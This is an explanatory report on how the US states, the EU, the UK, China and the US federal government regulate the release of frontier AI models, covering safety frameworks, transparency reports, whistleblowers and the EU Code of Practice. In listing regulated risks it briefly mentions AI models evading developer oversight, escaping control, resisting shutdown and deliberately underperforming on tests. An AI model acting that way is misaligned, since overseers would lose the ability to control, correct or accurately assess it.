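# Legal regulation of frontier AI model release in the US, the EU, the UK and China

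## What model release is and which legal tools can govern it

A developer releases an AI model when it makes the model available outside the company, whether to selected partners, paying customers or anyone who wants to download it. Governments worry mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, because a model that can find software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief. Until 2023, developers largely made release decisions on their own. Since then, several US states, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have each introduced duties for developers or set up a public body concerned with release, and since June 2026 the US federal government has intervened in individual releases. These governments differ in what they ask developers to do: disclose their safety plans, manage risk under a regulator,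 let government experts test the model, or wait for permission.

### Training, weights and compute

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. It gains its abilities through training rather than hand-coding. The developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The resulting strengths are called weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The weights are numbers stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, so most laws and codes on frontier AI include some duty to guard the weights against theft.

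Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the Biden administration set in 2023 for reporting to the federal government. In practice they would need longer, since chips seldom run at full speed.

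Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. More compute has tended to bring more capability, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, long before anyone could test the finished model. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can also help verify it. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter.

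Their advice to count only the main training run is now outdated. They gave it because later refinement (post-training) typically added around 1% to total training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. Training compute doesn't include computation during use, so two models with the same training compute can now differ a good deal in what they can do.

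### From internal use to open weights

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that each involves a trade-off between concentrating power and limiting risk. Four stages are enough for legal purposes, and a model can skip some of them.

It begins with internal use. The developer's own staff work with the model, often for months, and no outsider has access.

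The company may then give selected partners access to the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic provided access through *Project Glasswing* to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

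The next form of release is general access through a service, in which customers send requests over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public in this way on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. A developer can also offer the same model through both general and partner access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, which the company offers to everyone as Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and only to vetted organisations as Mythos. A law that attaches duties to "the release of a model" therefore has to specify whether offering the same model in a second form counts as a new release.

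The last stage is open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's weights and anyone may download, run and modify them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025.

Until the weights are published, the developer can still withdraw access. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer keeps control of the interface so that it can enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of users, so that the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a problem appears. The developer can do none of this once the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies.

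On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was disabling both models for all its customers, and one of them was a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. Withdrawing a hosted model is therefore fast, but it may cut off more users than intended, and the disruption grows with the number of people who depend on the model. Withdrawal also doesn't undo earlier misuse, since malicious code that a user obtained the day before still works.

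### The legal tools

Eight instruments recur in the debate. They differ mainly in who makes the final decision about a release, and when officials learn of it.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information but lets it decide whether to release the model. California's S.B. 53, the clearest example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Critics can point out that a framework lacks detail, but no California official may block the model's release for that reason.

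A risk-management duty governs how a developer handles a model's risks. The EU AI Act imposes this duty on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the models secure. A company that took poor precautions and openly described them would comply with a pure disclosure rule but breach this duty.

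Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares US state bills with international rules, gives California's usual deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting developers' duties under the AI Act, has more tiers, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health or to property.

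In an independent audit, an outsider checks a developer's claims. Illinois S.B. 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo one every year starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Filing is a registration that the authorities can refuse. In China, a company must register a chatbot with the internet regulator, and have the registration accepted, before it can lawfully offer the service to the public.

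Under a licensing regime, an activity is illegal until the government approves it, as is the case for new medicines in most countries. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but the idea has since lost support in Washington. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump created a voluntary scheme that lets developers show certain models to the government before release. He specified that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

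An export control restricts the transfer of goods or technology to foreigners, and its effect can be close to that of licensing. The directive of 12 June, for example, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign persons inside the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It also covered the company's own foreign employees, so it affected internal use. The president's order had disclaimed any licensing requirement only ten days earlier. The government lifted the control on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including cooperation on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

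A voluntary agreement, finally, rests on the developer's consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for testing before public release. The weakness of voluntary agreements is that developers may not follow through. At a summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's new testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

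### Bletchley, Washington and Seoul

Most of these ideas took shape within about seven months. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and it told the Commerce Department to demand information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered large general-purpose models that could, for instance, help a layman to make biological weapons, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards. Companies had to tell the government about:

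- training under way or planned, and how they protected it;
- who owned and held the weights, and the measures against theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until the department wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order required disclosure to the government, not to the public, and did not require approval for a release.

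Two days later, representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and of the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records their agreement that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration was not binding. A smaller meeting on 2 November produced a more practical understanding. Ten countries, the EU and a number of companies recognised the importance of working together to test new models before and after deployment, as recorded in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the same meeting.

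At the next summit, in Seoul, the focus moved from testing to company policy. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit in France. Under the text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to name thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it was not to develop or deploy the model. The update log of the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

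Many companies kept their word at least formally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The substance of their compliance looks weaker. CSIS cites an independent tracker of the Seoul promises that gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. These grades depend on one group's marking choices, but they help to explain why some legislators wanted to make the same documents a legal requirement.

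President Trump had already revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other executive actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A reporting duty created by executive order lasts only as long as presidents choose to keep it. The idea behind the voluntary Seoul framework lasted longer, and CSIS finds that a published safety framework is central to all the later state bills it compares.

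### The regimes at a glance

The table shows the legal position in December 2026. The start dates for the three states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the date for the European Commission's enforcement powers comes from BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Regime | Main instrument | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | Disclosure duty and incident reports | Binding | January 2026 |
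| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosure duty and incident reports | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Disclosure duty and independent audit | Binding | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Risk-management duty | Act binding; Code of Practice voluntary | Duties August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom, AISI | Testing by agreement | Voluntary | November 2023 |
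| China, rules on generative AI services | Filing and security assessment | Binding for services to the public | August 2023 |
| US federal, Executive Order 14409 | Government access before release | Voluntary | Order signed 2 June 2026 |
| US federal, directive to Anthropic | Export control | Binding on one company | 12 June 2026; lifted 30 June 2026 |

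## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all let developers of frontier models choose their own safeguards without state approval. Developers must publish these safeguards, follow them and describe them truthfully.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's S.B. 315 does so in stages over 2027 and 2028.

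The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "core regulatory template" common to all three, and whole paragraphs of the Illinois act repeat California's with little changed except the agencies' names. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of compute. Companies with less revenue that train such models have fewer duties.

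### The safety framework

The main document is the safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". Under the California text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write the framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

- the national standards, international standards and industry best practices it draws on;
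- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments;
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside assessors;
- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
- the security of unreleased weights;
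- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance meant to make all this happen;
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight.

The statute lists the topics a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. For instance, it requires the developer to set thresholds but does not indicate how dangerous a model may be before it crosses one. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft likewise noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

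The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which all three states define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal closely directs a model while breaking into a bank's systems, even a very costly attack seems to fall outside the definition, because a human is overseeing the model. Yet the danger of models helping human hackers was one reason Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

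These laws require developers to follow their own frameworks, whereas the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 were voluntary. If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release and then skips it, it has broken state law, even if no one is harmed. The attorney general can then sue for a civil penalty.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. It may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

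New York's version of this duty is slightly stricter. The current RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics. California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Illinois uses the California wording, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework duty until 1 January 2028.

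### The transparency report

The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers have to include only their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the document that leading developers already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make companies' claims about their models easier to verify.

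Under all three statutes, a developer "deploys" a model by letting an outside party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can send a model to government testers without having to publish anything. Publishing the weights clearly counts as deployment, and giving selected partners access for practical use appears to count too, because the definition sets no minimum number of users.

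The reporting requirement is less clear when a developer offers one underlying model in two forms, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A new report is due only if the second form is a "substantially modified version" of the first, and the statutes leave the developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that.

A developer may publish the report at the moment it releases the model, so outsiders can use it to judge the decision afterwards but have no guaranteed time to read the results and object beforehand.

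Illinois requires large developers to have a framework from 2028, but its clause on transparency reports has no starting date of its own and so seems to apply from 2027, when the act takes effect. For a year, developers would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice they should already have one, because California requires it.

### False statements and whistleblowers

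All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The wording does not limit the ban to the required documents, so it seems to cover blog posts and press interviews too. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty clauses name only large developers, so smaller ones must obey the ban but face no fine for breaking it.

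Outsiders will rarely know whether a company has followed its own procedures, but its staff may. California therefore protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. This protection does not cover reports to journalists. It also does not cover engineers with no safety role, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

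Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. Whoever reports a concern gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, but not any report that accuses them personally.

California backs these rights with rules that favour the employee in court. An employee who sues has to show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

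Illinois copies California's whistleblower protections and anonymous reporting channel, and adds its emergency management agency to the bodies employees may approach. It omits California's special court rules but leaves Illinois's general Whistleblower Act in force. Davis Wright Tremaine lists "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations" among the distinctive features of the Illinois law, but the California statute contains nearly the same ones. Of the three states' laws, only New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on whatever protection general employment law gives them.

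### Registration in New York and Illinois

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of the regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's names and addresses, its owners and three contact people. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, including those who held one in the previous five years. A listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. The statement lapses after two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

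Operating without a filed statement is unlawful, as it would be without a licence, but the statement contains nothing about the safety of any model, and the office cannot reject a complete one on safety grounds. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The requirement is useful mainly because it lets the state know which companies it is supervising and whom to call in an emergency.

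Registration under New York's RAISE Act is already open. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, ahead of the 1 January deadline. Illinois has a nearly identical registration duty, which begins on the same day and requires annual renewal. California does not require registration.

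The new office's power to write rules may be the more important distinctive feature of New York's law. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements if it finds they would help safety and transparency. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's key definitions, and the legislature has to enact them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
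|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Depth of framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | Same as California |
| Transparency report | By the moment of release | By the moment of release | By the moment of release; risk summaries machine-readable |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, with special court rules | No | Yes, without the special court rules |
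| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency power to add reporting duties | No | Yes | None stated in the act |

### How stricter drafts became disclosure laws

California first tried to pass a stronger law, SB 1047, in 2024. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised a version of the bill that covered models trained with at least $100 million of compute. Developers would have needed a reasonable written plan for preventing "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or $500 million in damage. They would also have had to follow the plan and publish it with their test results. S.B. 53 resembles much of this but does not require the plan to be "reasonable", a requirement that would have allowed the state to argue that a plan was too weak even if the developer had followed it fully.

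Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. S.B. 53 also singles out large models, so that objection cannot fully explain why it became law and S.B. 1047 did not. The duties also changed. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a "kill switch" and third-party audits among the requirements in earlier California proposals that the final law left out.

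After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. S.B. 53 adopted key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute's opening findings endorse the group's principles and present public information, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as the means to accountability.

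Amendments narrowed even S.B. 53 before it became law. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project), according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) that also describes amendments of 5 September, weeks before the signing. Another California State Assembly analysis lists changes that confined safety frameworks to large developers, removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and excluded risks from information that is already public in much the same form. However, the casualty threshold became stricter. An earlier draft counted only events with more than 100 deaths, while the final law counts those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

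New York retreated more sharply because the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also required reasonable safety protocols. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted both provisions with approval. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

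Hochul signed the rewritten RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It repealed the entire article that the December act had added to New York's business law and replaced it with one based mostly on the California model, without the ban on releasing models of unreasonable risk. Many descriptions of the act on law firms' websites predate March and still include the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the later text.

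### The case for disclosure

California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. Supporters argue that a common legal duty makes companies' disclosures easier to compare and prevents a company from quietly stopping them when competition increases. They also argue that it removes a disadvantage for careful companies, whose rivals could otherwise save time and avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing.

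They also argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical rules. Developers understand their models best, and a safeguard that works this year may be obsolete the next. The findings describe using industry's expertise while building evidence that everyone can examine. On this view, a legislature that fixed a particular test in law in 2025 would probably have chosen the wrong one, whereas published frameworks and results show which practices work and give later lawmakers evidence to use. Hochul's complaint also supports disclosure, because a company told to avoid "unreasonable" risk can't be sure in advance how a court will interpret the word, but it can know whether it has followed its own written procedure.

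Complying takes little effort, at least for companies that already publish system cards, and the revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work. This helps explain why some developers could accept the approach. Anthropic itself proposed a law of this type, which would require large developers to write and follow a framework before deployment but exempt start-ups.

The governors who signed the laws also pointed to inaction in Washington. Newsom presented S.B. 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed S.B. 315, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described it as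 a way to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

### Weak standards, openly published

One objection to these laws is that a developer can set itself a low standard, meet it and lawfully release a dangerous model. For example, a company's framework might allow it to sell a model that gives expert help with biological weapons as long as customers first promise not to misuse it. If the company published that rule, followed it and reported its test results honestly, it would be hard to find a breach of any of the three statutes.

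Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that over the past two years all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their safety promises, with no external standard to stop them. The first claim is true of the three state laws. The second matters more because it suggests that companies lower their standards when keeping them becomes inconvenient.

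Defenders of disclosure can reply that the company in the example would at least have to publish its weak standard, so customers, investors, journalists and legislators could read it. Staff could report the company for failing to follow it, and the company would have to publicly justify lowering the standard later. The statutes also leave other legal remedies intact, so someone harmed by a model could still sue for negligence and use the framework as evidence of what the company knew.

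Disclosure laws work well against a developer that lies or ignores its own rules. They are much less effective against one that is open about being careless, because they then rely on bad publicity to change its decision, and a company in a close race may judge that the publicity won't do enough harm to matter. The 30-day period for publishing a justification is also a weakness, because a developer can relax its framework, release a model under the new terms and justify the change weeks later. The transparency report would still have to appear with the model.

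The duty to comply may also make frameworks vaguer. Because the attorney general can enforce every specific promise, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write "we may conduct further testing" instead of naming the test. New York's law offers some protection against this because it requires detail and authorizes rulemaking, while California's law does neither.

The legislative findings in both California's and New York's acts state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but neither act makes due care a duty. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the New York senator who had introduced the rewritten RAISE Act, proposed a bill to fill part of this gap. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable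 levels of catastrophic risk". The bill, which is not law, would revive the idea of unreasonable risk that New York had dropped two months earlier. But regulators would have to specify in advance what the standard requires, which partly answers Hochul's objection.

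## Risk-management duties in the European Union

The European Union already imposes the kind of duty that New York dropped. Under its AI Act, a company that puts one of the most capable models on the EU market must assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model creates. The company answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Supporters of this approach think a developer should reduce risk to an acceptable level before release and should have to justify its judgement to a regulator.

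### How a model comes under the stricter duties

Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market have some duties for every model and several more for a model with "systemic risk". The Act's definition appears in *Article 55*, part of an online edition of the law by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from its foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. Unlike the definitions of "catastrophic risk" in the US state laws, this one sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

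A model can enter this class in two ways, as Steptoe explains. It may match or exceed the most advanced models in capability, which the law presumes once training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise, the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission, the criteria for designation include test results, the number of users and the tools a model can operate. Designation can therefore apply to a model that took little compute to train but turned out to be dangerous or very widely used.

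The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will meet it. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the deadline can fall well before the model is finished. The developer may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the stricter duties apply if the argument does not persuade the Commission. A developer gains little by failing to notify, since the Commission may designate any such model that it discovers by other means.

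### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The basic duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The developer of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
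- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that arise from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers.

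Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate" risks but doesn't specify how far they must reduce them. The European approach depends on the standard of "acceptable" risk, which comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to comply with the Act. One of the Code's three chapters, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with systemic risk.

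A signatory must first write a safety framework, as a large developer in California must, but the Code requires more. The company has to state and justify its criteria for accepting a risk. It must estimate when it will have a model with a higher level of risk than any it has now, and describe what part governments' views play in its release decisions. It must also send the AI Office the unredacted framework.

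Before it puts a model on the market, the company must carry out a full risk assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

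The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to democratic processes or critical infrastructure, and write scenarios of how each could arise. The EU's range of risks is wider than that of the US state laws, which don't mention manipulation. The entry on cyberattacks includes models that make human hackers much more effective, which the state definitions seem to leave out.

The company then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". Testers have to draw out at least as much capability as the likely attackers could, because a weaker test makes the model look safer than it is. They must also allow for the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and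 usually requires independent outside evaluators as well.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. It must explain how using these tiers keeps risk acceptable, and include a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail.

Suppose a company's lower tier for cyberattacks covers models that can find common software flaws, and its upper tier covers models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Tests place a new model just below the upper tier. Without a margin, the company could release the model with the lighter safeguards, but a margin requires it to consider that customers may later connect the model to better tools and that its testers may have missed something.

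Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also justify how their thresholds keep risk acceptable. California imposes neither requirement on developers.

Withholding a model need not be permanent, because the company can add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning. For example, it might remove dangerous material from the training data, filter users' requests or limit access to vetted customers. Security against theft has to take account of outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code's security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

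### The model report

The company sets out its assessment in a model report for the AI Office, which includes:

- how it developed the model and expects people to use it;
- the system prompt, meaning the instructions that the model receives before a user's first message;
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold;
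- the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
- its general plans for developing the model further over the next six months.

The conditions attached to the argument are especially useful to a regulator. If a company accepts a cyber risk because its filter stops nearly all attacks, and researchers then publish a reliable way around the filter, the company's reason for accepting the risk has changed, so it must update the report.

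The report must also describe the model's versions and how their risks and safeguards differ. A signatory would therefore have to cover both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whereas the US state laws leave this unclear.

Under the Code, the AI Office receives far more information than California's officials do, but the public gets less than it does under the US state laws. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

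| When | What the developer must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or knowing it will | Notify the Commission | AI Act |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release in the EU | Finish and approve the framework | Code |
| Before release | Complete the full risk assessment | Code |
| By the time of release | Give the AI Office the model report | Code |
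| At least every six months, for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Update the model report | Code |
| At least every 12 months after release | Review the framework | Code |

A signatory must submit its model report by the time it releases the model, but doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to respond. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, it may send the full report, with the complete test results, up to 15 business days after release. In that case, the signatory must immediately supply an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

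### Who signed, and what signing changes

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the Code. A later list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

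Meta is not on the list of signatories, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was partly right about the Code's scope, since its acceptance tiers and safety margins do not appear in the Act, but a code that only repeated Article 55 would have given companies no guidance.

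Companies that refuse to sign the Code have the same duties under the Act but must prove compliance differently. A signatory can rely on the Code to show compliance, and the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Other companies must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company like Meta may therefore choose how to manage risk, but it must still do so. It could also argue in court that the Act requires less than the Code does, which a signatory would find awkward to argue.

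Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The Act gives a legal presumption of compliance only to developers that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, companies can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

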